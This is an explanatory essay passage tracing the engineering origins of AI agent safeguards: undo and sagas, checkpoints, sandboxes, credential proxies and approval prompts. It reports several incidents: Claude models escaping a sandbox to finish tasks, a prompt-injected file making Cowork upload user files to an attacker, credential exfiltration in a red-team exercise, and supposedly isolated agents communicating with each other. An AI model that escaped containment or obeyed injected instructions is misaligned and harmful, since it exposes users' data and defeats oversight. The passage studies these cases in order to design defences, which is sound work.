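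An agent could face a similar problem when a customer, Ana, asks to upgrade her subscription.

| Step | What the agent does | Stored compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes Ana's plan from Basic to Pro in the company's database | Change the plan back to Basic |
| 2 | Charges her card $40 through a payment company | Refund $40 |
| 3 | Emails her a receipt, but the mail server rejects the address | None, because the step failed |

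Suppose the company does not allow a charge without a receipt, so it has to cancel the upgrade. A single database transaction could not do this, because the charge is in the payment company's system. If the company kept the transaction open until the email step and then aborted it, the abort would restore the Basic plan but not refund the charge. Ana would have paid $40 and still be on the Basic plan.

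With a saga, the software refunds the $40 first and then changes the plan back. The database looks the same as before, but Ana's card statement shows a charge and a refund. Colombo and Pace distinguished compensation from rollback on this point, since a rollback leaves no evidence of the action or its reversal.

A compensation can also go wrong. If the payment company issues the refund but its reply gets lost, the software may send the request again, and Ana could receive $80. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* explains that compensations therefore have to be idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. If the refund keeps failing, the software has to alert a person.

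The task was also easier to reverse because the email came last. If the agent had sent the receipt first and the card payment had then failed, Ana would have had a receipt for something she had not bought, and the agent could only have sent her a correction.

### Undo in word processors, servers and version control

In a word processor, undo reverses a person's actions one at a time. According to an article in Salon (2000), the programmer has to save all the information that each action changes and write a matching undo function, which makes the program at least three times as complex. The article gave sending an email as an example of an action that no undo function can reverse.

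Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, wanted to give the people who run servers the kind of undo that word processors already had. They cited studies attributing roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to mistakes by these operators. Their prototype was an email server. If an operator sets up a spam filter badly, it may start removing genuine messages. Restoring an old backup brings those messages back but loses everything that arrived after the backup. Brown and Patterson's system avoided this loss in three steps:

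1. Rewind: the system returns everything on the server, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs fixing.
3. Replay: the system repeats all the deliveries and user requests since the snapshot, this time with the corrected filter.

The replay works only if the log records what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message. Replaying a log of the resulting changes to the data would also bring back the damage. Brown and Patterson rewound the whole server because they assumed that any part of it might have gone wrong in an unforeseen way. The same assumption is reasonable for a machine on which an agent has been running commands.

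Rewinding the server did not change what people had already seen. If a user had read a message that the corrected filter then removed, the system put a note of apology and explanation in the mailbox. When the server could not deliver a message, it sent the sender a notice that it would keep trying. It held back the final failure notice, typically for four hours, because that notice could not be withdrawn. If an operator spotted and fixed the fault within that time, the message could still be delivered.

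Programmers had their own form of rollback in version-control systems such as Git, which Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 for Linux developers. Gray had discussed databases that worked similarly, adding a new version of each value instead of overwriting the old one.

### GoEx, an early design for agents

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) combined several of these tools to supervise language-model agents. It is a runtime, a program that carries out the actions a language model proposes. Nearly all of the researchers were at the University of California, Berkeley.

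Patil and colleagues observed that people find it hard to check code before it runs but much easier to check what it did. They compared this to baking, where tasting the cake tells you more than reading the recipe. GoEx therefore lets the agent act first and then asks the user whether to keep the result, which they called post-facto validation. This approach is reasonable only if the user can reverse a bad result or knows that the damage has a limit. The researchers accepted that checking the process might be better for some work, such as an audit report.

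#### Pairs of actions and undo-actions

GoEx pairs each request to a web service with an undo-action. When the agent sends a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, GoEx looks in a table for a request that would reverse it. If the table has no entry, GoEx has the language model write one and later records in the table whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues admitted that this gives no guarantee, but they aimed for the model to be "wrong at most once" for each kind of request. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know are reversible.

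The pairs have to be specific. "Delete a Slack message" reverses "send a Slack message" only if the request also identifies which messages to delete and how many.

#### Databases and files

GoEx offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The language model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx tests on a small imitation of the database before asking the user to confirm. Other people can keep using the real database in the meantime, but the reverse operation may have unexpected effects. GoEx can also leave a database transaction open until the user decides, then commit it or roll it back. This method is slower, but the database guarantees the result.

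GoEx handles files in much the same way. It can test a model-written reversal on a copy of the folder or use Git to return to an earlier version. Git tracks only the folder where it is set up, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder.

#### Limits where undo is impossible

For actions such as sending an email, GoEx limits the possible damage instead. An agent with permission to read email but not to send it cannot write to the wrong person. GoEx also decides which login details to release by searching the user's request for the name of a service. If the user asks to send a Slack message, GoEx releases the Slack login but not the one for the user's bank. Because it only matches text, mentioning the bank for any reason might release that login too.

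In Ana's case, GoEx could have held the database transaction open and looked up the refund that reverses a card payment, but it could not have recalled an email the agent had already sent.

#### What the reference list contains

Patil and colleagues built GoEx entirely from existing software, including Git, database transactions and Docker, a program for running containers. Judged by the components it reuses, GoEx's undo mechanism came from software engineering.

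Its reference list supports the same conclusion. Patil and colleagues cited Haerder and Reuter's paper, one of the 42 entries, for the guarantees that databases provide. They took the idea of grouping actions between checkpoints from systems that process continuous streams of data. They also cited documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, and Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers. Both offer a "dry run", which tests a command without carrying it out, and they suggested that other services could use dry runs to show people what an agent was about to do. Papers from the 1970s on protection in operating systems appear as background to another project's method of isolating agents.

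None of the 42 works is about impact measures or safe exploration, though at least four people who had worked on those problems co-wrote papers on the list. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and Christiano also co-wrote a cited paper on training language models from human preferences, and Steinhardt co-wrote one on finding knowledge inside language models. The fourth, Pieter Abbeel, helped develop the method that kept a simulated Mars rover within reach of home, and co-wrote a cited paper on attacks against language models. Abbeel was also a professor at Berkeley, so the GoEx researchers could easily have known about safe exploration, but nothing in GoEx resembles the rover's method.

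The researchers considered whether better training could stop agents from making mistakes. They thought it promising but difficult, partly because it is hard to predict what an action will do in the real world. They didn't mention impact measures, though this would have been a natural place to do so, which is some evidence that their approach to undo and rollback didn't come from reinforcement learning theory.

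It is weak evidence, however, because the list also leaves out engineering predecessors. GoEx's undo-actions work like the compensations in a saga, but Patil and colleagues cited no work on sagas. They also did not cite *Undo for Operators*, although Brown and Patterson had worked at Berkeley too and studied undo for email. The case for an engineering origin therefore depends more on GoEx's components than on its citations.

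### Checkpoints in shipped agents

Several coding agents now come with checkpoints that save and restore files. Anthropic documents them for Claude Code, Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* for Hermes Agent, and AWS for Kiro.

| Agent | What it saves | What a rollback leaves unrestored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A copy of each file before one of its editing tools changes it; every prompt that starts a turn is a checkpoint | Most changes by shell commands; edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts |
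| Hermes Agent | A snapshot of the project before it edits a file or runs a command that could destroy one | Files in containers; uncommitted edits in a repository inside the project; files over 10 MB; any folder with more than 50,000 files |
| Kiro | Files that change during a session, in a separate "shadow" repository | Files outside the working folder; everything once the session ends |

None of these checkpoints would have helped with Ana's upgrade. They can restore a script that the agent wrote, but they can't undo the change to her plan, her card payment or a sent email. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code's checkpoints do not track file changes made by shell commands, so a file that the agent deletes in the shell may be lost permanently.

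Hermes Agent's rollback feature is the one most clearly derived from version control, because it stores its snapshots in a hidden Git repository and does not work unless Git is installed. Claude Code's method of copying a file before changing it is harder to trace, because the precaution is so obvious that it may not have come from any particular source.

Nous Research leaves checkpoints off by default, on the grounds that most users never use the rollback command and the snapshots take up a lot of space. It had to decide whether the protection justified the storage in every session, while reinforcement learning researchers had to choose how heavily to penalise irreversible changes.

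Two features of Hermes Agent nevertheless resemble ideas from AI research. One is the list of commands that trigger a snapshot, including those that delete, move or overwrite files. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner would likewise copy a file to tape before deleting it, but it inferred that a command would violate a constraint, whereas Nous Research wrote a fixed list of commands. Backing up files before deleting them is also common practice among system administrators.

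The other feature protects changes that somebody else made. If a user edits a file after the agent has worked on it, a full rollback wipes out both edits. The inaction baseline solved a similar problem for Krakovna and colleagues, involving the sushi on the conveyor belt. Hermes Agent keeps a record of each file as the agent last wrote it, and a rollback skips any file that no longer matches the record, unless the user asks for a full restore.

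Both methods separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, but Hermes Agent does so by comparing a file with a stored fingerprint of its contents, which requires no prediction. Software that copies or synchronises files routinely uses this technique. Anyone whose edits had disappeared in a rollback would want a feature like this, so the two methods more likely arose independently. The case for a theoretical origin would be much stronger if Hermes Agent estimated what the project would have looked like without the agent.

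### Research on agent rollback in 2026

*Revisable by Design* studies what happens when a user changes an instruction while the agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those with an exact inverse; those the agent can only compensate for; and those with no acceptable compensation. These classes are close to Gray's three kinds of action, with compensation added. The paper cites Garcia-Molina and Salem for the saga pattern, and it also cites a 1992 work on compensation in long transactions.

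They also defined a reversibility ratio for each task:

reversibility ratio = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for the task)

In Ana's case, the agent can reverse the plan change exactly but can only compensate for the charge and the email, so the ratio is 1/3. If the agent also had a tool for looking up her account, the ratio would rise to 2/4, although the upgrade would be no easier to undo. The ratio describes the set of tools and is a poor measure of how much harm any one of them could do.

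When the user's new instruction conflicts with something the agent has done, the method finds the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse and goes back to just before it. If Ana asked to pay with a different card, the agent would refund the first card and continue from there, without redoing the change to her plan. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools and the language model DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

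*Revisable by Design* comes close to the theory of impact measures in one sentence, which says that an irreversible action permanently shrinks the set of outcomes an agent can still reach. Relative reachability turns this observation into a penalty. But the agent in *Revisable by Design* receives no penalty and uses no baseline, and the paper credits its classes to database theory. Its review of earlier work includes an AI tradition, plan repair in classical planning, but treats it as a separate problem because it assumes that the goal stays the same. The paper and the theory of impact measures probably arrived at the idea of reachable outcomes independently.

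*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself decide when to go back. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and the agent's earlier context (the text the model was working from) and adds the note. The paper names DMTCP and CRIU, two tools that save the state of running programs, as earlier work on checkpoints. It describes the agent in notation common in reinforcement learning, with a policy that moves an environment from one state to the next. The notation is a small sign of influence from reinforcement learning in general, but it is much older than impact measures and plays no part in restoring files or context.

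AgentRewind adds rollback mainly to help agents finish long tasks. On a set of 82 engineering tasks, agents that could rewind succeeded more often than agents that kept going, started over or had a safety model reject risky actions. Developers may therefore want checkpoints even if they never think about irreversible harm. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it does not undo network requests or calls to outside services.

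Restoring a checkpoint can cause new mistakes when the checkpoint doesn't capture all the effects of an agent's actions. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. The restored files have no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay for a second laptop.

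Their solution is to keep every authorisation in a record that the agent cannot edit and a restore does not erase. If the agent asks for the same approval again, the system reuses the first one and blocks a payment to the second supplier. Gray's accountants kept their books in much the same way, leaving every entry in place and working out what to do next from the full history.

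## Where did sandboxing and least privilege come from?

Rollback can restore a changed file, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. Security engineers have long tried to prevent that kind of damage by limiting what a program can access. Much of their early work dealt with programs that people needed to run but had no reason to trust.

### The confinement problem

Suppose a company processes its payroll with another firm's tax program. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how the company could stop the program from sending the payroll data to that firm. He wrote that operating systems could already run an untrusted program in a controlled environment, and that a cautious customer would give it access only to the data it needed. But the program could still leak that data, and a leak, unlike a tax error, would usually leave the customer no evidence.

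Some of the leaks on Lampson's list were obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner could read, or sending it in a message. The program could also hide a little information in the bill for its services. In the least obvious leak, the program alternated between heavy and light work to send a coded signal to any other program that noticed the machine slowing down. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody had intended it to carry information.

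Forbidding a program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined in the same way. Where a channel has to stay open, as with the bill, the customer should determine what goes through it.

### Three principles from 1975

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computer security. The three that matter most for agents are least privilege, safe defaults and complete mediation.

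Saltzer and Schroeder applied least privilege to both users and programs, and said its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It is therefore directly relevant to an agent that deletes the wrong branches without any attacker being involved. However, most of their paper was about unauthorised use, and their definition of protection excluded features that could prevent only mistakes.

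Under safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. They argued that it makes designers' mistakes easier to catch, because somebody soon complains about a rule that permits too little, while a rule that forbids too little may go unnoticed until the damage happens.

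Git accepts more than one form of the command that deletes a branch on a server. If a list of forbidden commands includes only one form, an agent can delete the branch with another. If the system instead permits the agent only to update its own branch, every form of the deletion command fails, including any the designer didn't know about.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because somebody might since have withdrawn the permission.

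### Janus, a sandbox for helper programs

In the 1990s, web browsers relied on separate helper programs to display many kinds of downloaded documents. One helper, Ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of code, and older versions let a malicious document read or change the user's files. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) presented Janus, a program that restricted what such helpers could access, in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*. They decided against rewriting every helper, which was too much work, and against modifying the operating system, which they thought too risky.

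A program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. Janus relied on this, using a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to pause a helper whenever it made a call that needed checking. The helper continued if a rule allowed the call; otherwise, the call failed.

Under the sample policy, a helper had full use of one folder and could read a few shared files elsewhere. It could not connect to the internet, and it could draw on the screen only through a proxy, a go-between program that filtered out dangerous requests. Janus also monitored every program that the helper started, as Lampson's confinement rule required. In tests with Ghostscript and a video player, Janus caused no significant slowdown.

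Goldberg and colleagues also ran two ordinary shells inside Janus. The shells worked normally until someone tried to violate its policy, and then they displayed an error. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, so most of the setup now used to sandbox them already existed in 1996.

The paper also shows that a bibliography can omit the source of an idea. It names "the Principle of Least Privilege" three times without citing Saltzer and Schroeder for it. It does credit the word "sandboxing" to Wahbe and colleagues, who had used it for a somewhat different technique that protected trusted code from untrusted code in the same area of memory.

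Janus worked best for programs that needed few privileges. Goldberg and colleagues expected web browsers to be harder to contain because they need broad access to the network. They suggested controlling that access with proxies that firewall developers had already built. AI agents are hard to contain for the same reason, and the companies that sell them also use proxies to control their network access.

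### Containers and virtual machines

*A Flexible Containment Mechanism for Executing Untrusted Code* (Peterson, Bishop and Pandey, 2002) described running programs inside containers or sandboxes as "a widely used technique" and used the two words interchangeably. Today "container" usually means a package that gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network while sharing the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system.

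A virtual machine provides stronger separation. It imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from the real one. The idea is older than Janus. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed IBM's VM/370 among systems that isolated users from one another, and observed that a fully isolated user might as well have a private computer.

### What happens when a sandboxed agent runs a command

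Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, explains how the company applies these methods to shell commands. Suppose a user turns on the sandbox and allows commands inside it to run without approval. The agent then runs a script that deletes temporary files from the project, changes a settings file in the user's home folder and downloads a software package.

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's permission rules. A rule that forbids the command stops it here. Commands to delete the home folder or other critical locations still need the user's approval.
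2. Claude Code starts the script inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. By default, the script can read most of the computer but can write only to the project folder and its subfolders.
3. The script deletes the temporary files. They are inside the project folder, so the operating system allows it.
4. The script tries to change the settings file. The file is outside the project folder, so the operating system refuses and the attempt fails.
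5. The script tries to download the package. Its only route to the internet is through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the address against a list of approved domains, and if the domain is new, Claude Code asks the user about it.

Any program the script starts has the same limits. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)*, a Python version of Anthropic's sandbox software, includes examples of blocked commands. Trying to read a protected login key produces the message "Operation not permitted", and requesting an unapproved website produces "Connection blocked by network allowlist".

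If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can retry it outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has turned this option off. The retried command goes through the ordinary permission process.

The sandbox might not have saved the branches in the earlier example. Once the user has approved the server's domain, the proxy checks only the server's name, and the rest of the request is encrypted, so the proxy can't distinguish downloading the latest code from deleting a colleague's branch. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also protects local branches. Its sandbox makes a project's Git records read-only by default, although the agent can edit the folder's other files, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

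Claude Code only partly follows the 1975 principles. Its sandbox denies writing and network access unless they are specifically allowed, as safe defaults require, but it allows reading unless that is specifically denied. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without it. The sandbox also doesn't check every access, because it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for editing files use a separate permission system.

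### The components of shipped sandboxes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the boundaries around three of the company's products. OpenAI's documentation gives similar details for Codex.

| Product | What enforces the boundary | Main limits by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, when it runs code | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | No access to the user's computer; files last for one session |
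| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux | Writes only to the project folder; network access only to approved domains |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and HCS on Windows | Access only to the folders that the user shares |
| Codex on the user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux; a separate sandbox on Windows | Writes only to the working folder; no network access |
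| Codex in the cloud | Containers on OpenAI's systems | No internet access while the agent works |

Seatbelt is part of macOS. Bubblewrap is an open-source program that isolates other programs on Linux, and seccomp is a Linux kernel feature that filters system calls. gVisor handles a container's system calls itself, so the program inside has little direct contact with the real kernel.

Anthropic based the strength of each boundary partly on what users could judge for themselves. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command. Cowork is for general office work, and its users may not recognise a command that finds and deletes certain files, so Anthropic used a virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside it, but nothing worked when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that controls the agent outside and left only code execution inside.

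OpenAI has changed components too. In November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used Landlock, another Linux kernel feature, to restrict file access. OpenAI later switched to bubblewrap.

### What the components show about descent

These components are strong evidence of an engineering origin because they enforce the agent's restrictions. Without bubblewrap, Claude Code on Linux would have no sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Seatbelt because Apple had already built it into macOS. Two teams could independently think of putting a boundary around a program, but their use of the same component shows that they drew on existing software. Anthropic also points out that gVisor and seccomp have withstood well-resourced attackers for far longer than AI agents have existed.

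None of the components needs a language model to work. Anthropic has released its sandbox software for general use, and a developer could run an ordinary program in it. Conversely, gVisor's developers (2026) ran three AI agents and a chat server in gVisor sandboxes. They admitted that the setup had no practical purpose, but it showed that their existing software could contain almost any part of an agent system.

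The settings also suggest that sandboxing came from software engineering rather than reinforcement learning theory. A user or administrator gives the sandbox a list of folders and a list of domains. An impact measure would need a baseline, a way to measure how far the world had moved from it, and a weight for the penalty, but the sandbox settings that Anthropic and OpenAI describe include none of these. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is part of the theory's own literature, credited sandboxing to computer security.

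Anthropic has also explained that it reuses old tools because agents, though they may be a new kind of software, read files, open network connections and start processes like any other program. The company found that the standard components held up, while a network proxy it had built itself let data out. It now advises other developers to be wary of custom components. This evidence depends on companies being willing to describe their products. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a note on Anthropic's post of the same name, complained that sandboxing products rarely have thorough documentation.

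As with Git, the components are weaker evidence of why the designers wanted the safeguard. But most of these boundaries do not distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. A sandboxed agent can delete the only copy of a file in the project folder but can't make a harmless change to a file outside it.

Two features deal more directly with irreversible actions, as the theory does. Cowork lets users share a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. When Codex starts, it checks whether the project folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there; if not, it recommends read-only access. The agent therefore gets more freedom where somebody can undo its changes, much as it would under a penalty on irreversible actions.

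Programmers' own habits are enough to explain both features without the theory, though. Codex only has to detect version control, and does not estimate which states the agent could still reach. OpenAI's advice to commit changes often, so that users can roll back in small steps, is ordinary programming practice. The no-delete mode is a simple permission, and an agent that can write to a file may still be able to destroy its contents by overwriting them.

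### The 84% fall in permission prompts

Besides improving safety, sandboxing had commercial appeal because an agent that stays within a boundary can work with fewer interruptions. When Anthropic introduced its sandboxing feature, it reported an 84% fall in permission prompts in internal use (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). It repeated the figure in May 2026 without giving the number of users, the period or the method of comparison.

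The 84% figure may not apply to other people, since Anthropic's employees may give Claude different tasks than its customers do. Some fall was also inevitable, because in the mode described above, a command that stays inside the sandbox runs without a prompt. The figure therefore largely reflects how much of the work fitted inside the sandbox, and doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

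The figure is more useful as evidence of Anthropic's motive. The company built the sandbox partly to reduce approval fatigue, where users see so many prompts that they stop reading them. This was a practical problem with an earlier safeguard, and Anthropic had reason to solve it whether or not anyone there had read the reinforcement learning research on side effects.

### An untrusted model

Security engineers' approach needed some changes for agents. Lampson's tax program had an owner who might want the data, and the helpers in Janus had bugs that an outsider could exploit. Anthropic plans for careless or malicious users and outside attackers, but it also treats the model itself as a source of danger. Its Claude models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task, without being told to escape. The company expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at getting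 around restrictions.

Least privilege had always covered accidents, so it is easy to exaggerate how new its use for AI agents was. But agents can cause a different kind of accident, because an agent trying to finish its task may look for another route when the operating system refuses a request, which a program with an ordinary bug doesn't do.

Anthropic designed Cowork's virtual machine to protect users in case Claude should "behave in a misaligned manner". The word "misaligned" comes from AI safety research, so that field may be part of why Anthropic added the boundary. This is a small piece of evidence that theory contributed, and it concerns AI safety in general. Anthropic's post does not mention impact measures or safe exploration, and the virtual machine works the same way whatever the reason for using it.

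### Credentials outside the sandbox

Companies have also moved credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, out of the agent's reach. GoEx limited the damage an agent could do by releasing only the credentials that a request seemed to need. Several later products let the agent use an account without giving it the credentials.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine. They included reading the employee's login details for Amazon's cloud service and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier had nothing suspicious to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and the network could have stopped the leak.

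The web version of Claude Code keeps Git credentials out of the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the agent has a substitute credential that works only with a special proxy. When the agent sends code changes, the proxy checks the substitute credential and what the agent is trying to do. For instance, it can confirm that the changes are going to the branch the user chose. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub, which hosts the code.

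This check could protect branches that an ordinary network filter would miss. If the agent tried to delete a colleague's branch, the proxy could refuse the request because it involved a different branch. The agent couldn't bypass the proxy, because GitHub would not accept the substitute credential.

Other products separate credentials in different ways. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. Codex in the cloud makes secrets available while it sets up a project, then removes them before the agent starts work. OpenAI (2026) requires Codex to keep login credentials in the operating system's secure store when its own staff use it.

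Even Anthropic's Git proxy fits an old idea, the "protected subsystem" described by Saltzer and Schroeder. This is a set of programs that alone can touch certain data, while everyone else has to go through designated entry points. In the proxy's case, the protected data is the real credential. Anthropic does not say where it got the idea, and anyone worried about agents leaking passwords might have thought of it independently.

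### The confinement problem in 2026

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

Anthropic's Cowork had a leak of the kind that Lampson worried about. Cowork cannot work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its network proxy allowed all traffic to them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could exploit this with a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. When Claude read the file, it followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

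Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what a confined program could send through such a channel. Anthropic's repair is similar. A new proxy inside the virtual machine accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token for the user's own session, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic does not cite Lampson and could have worked out the repair from the leak itself, so security engineers may have reached similar solutions independently.

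## Where did confirmation prompts come from, and what is replacing them?

Most of an agent's work can happen inside a sandbox, but some tasks require it to act outside, for instance to publish code or send an email. At first, coding agents asked the user to approve most of these actions, using the kind of confirmation prompt that programmers had been writing for decades.

### From "Are you sure?" to change approval

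In the 1979 edition of the Unix operating system, the command for deleting files had an option that required the user to confirm each deletion. MS-DOS, Microsoft's system for early personal computers, displayed "Are you sure (Y/N)?" when a user entered a command to delete everything in a folder. Desktop systems later put the same question in a dialog box.

These prompts ask people to confirm their own commands, so they mainly catch slips, such as a mistyped folder name. They help less when someone wrongly believes the folder contains nothing important, because that person will confirm.

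Other safeguards bring in a second person. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles included "separation of privilege", which requires two separate keys before a system acts. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Companies that run large computer systems use a milder version called change approval. An engineer describes a proposed change and how to reverse it, and a colleague or committee approves the plan before anyone alters the live system.

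An agent's confirmation prompt works more like change approval than like the old Unix question it resembles, because the user is checking an action the agent chose. The user usually has less information than a change reviewer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products showed a raw command on a single line, and some asked "Allow this action?" with no context. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

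### Habituation to warnings

People pay less attention to a message each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans in which the brain's response to security warnings weakened with repetition.

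When nearly every prompt is harmless, reading each one closely takes time and almost never changes the answer. Users who are asked to confirm everything therefore learn to stop reading the prompts, so their habituation is not simply carelessness.

### Approval in OpenAI's 2023 white paper

In 2023, before coding agents were common, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommended human approval for certain actions. In one of its examples, an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

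Shavit and colleagues argued that users should have to authorise some decisions in advance, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse, because these are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They thought this especially necessary because nobody could yet test agents well enough to predict their behaviour. They also suggested that users could check more easily reversible actions afterwards from a log.

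The white paper called approval "a standard way to limit egregious failures" and cited *Humans in the Loop*, a law article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price. Its warning about hurried approvals cited a paper by Zerilli and colleagues on people's control over automated decisions. Its advice to forbid some actions entirely cited a report on risk assessment from Trail of Bits, a computer security company. None of these works comes from research on impact measures or safe exploration. The white paper also cited a paper on side effects by Krakovna and colleagues, but only for separate advice that agents should prefer the least disruptive way to reach a goal.

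Shavit and colleagues also anticipated the main weakness of approval. A user with many actions to approve has little time to consider each one, so the approvals could become a "rubber stamp". They mentioned minimum review times as a possible remedy but left the question open. Their white paper also described a second AI system, perhaps a classifier, that checks the agent's actions against the user's goals. It would be faster and cheaper than a person, though an attack that hijacked the agent might hijack the monitor as well. Monitors of this kind have since begun to replace confirmation prompts.

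### What users do with the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve most of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people examine plans more closely than commands. A plan usually comes once, before the work starts, and explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Some products, including the coding agent Devin, ask users to approve the plan instead of each step. This interrupts users less, but gives them no say over what the agent improvises when the plan fails.

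Many users had avoided the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effects clear.

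Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its approval prompts much more carefully than others do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). This could be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

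Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without checking them carefully. The survey cannot show that inspecting diffs made developers more careful, but like the figures on plans, it suggests that people review better when they have something concrete to read.

### The study of 1,053 testers

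To test manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so nothing dangerous could run.

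The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's action classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which gives the full breakdown of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

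The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding the testers to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

The study also measured habituation. Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers may have grown tired, or they may have learned to expect harmless prompts after seeing dozens in a row.

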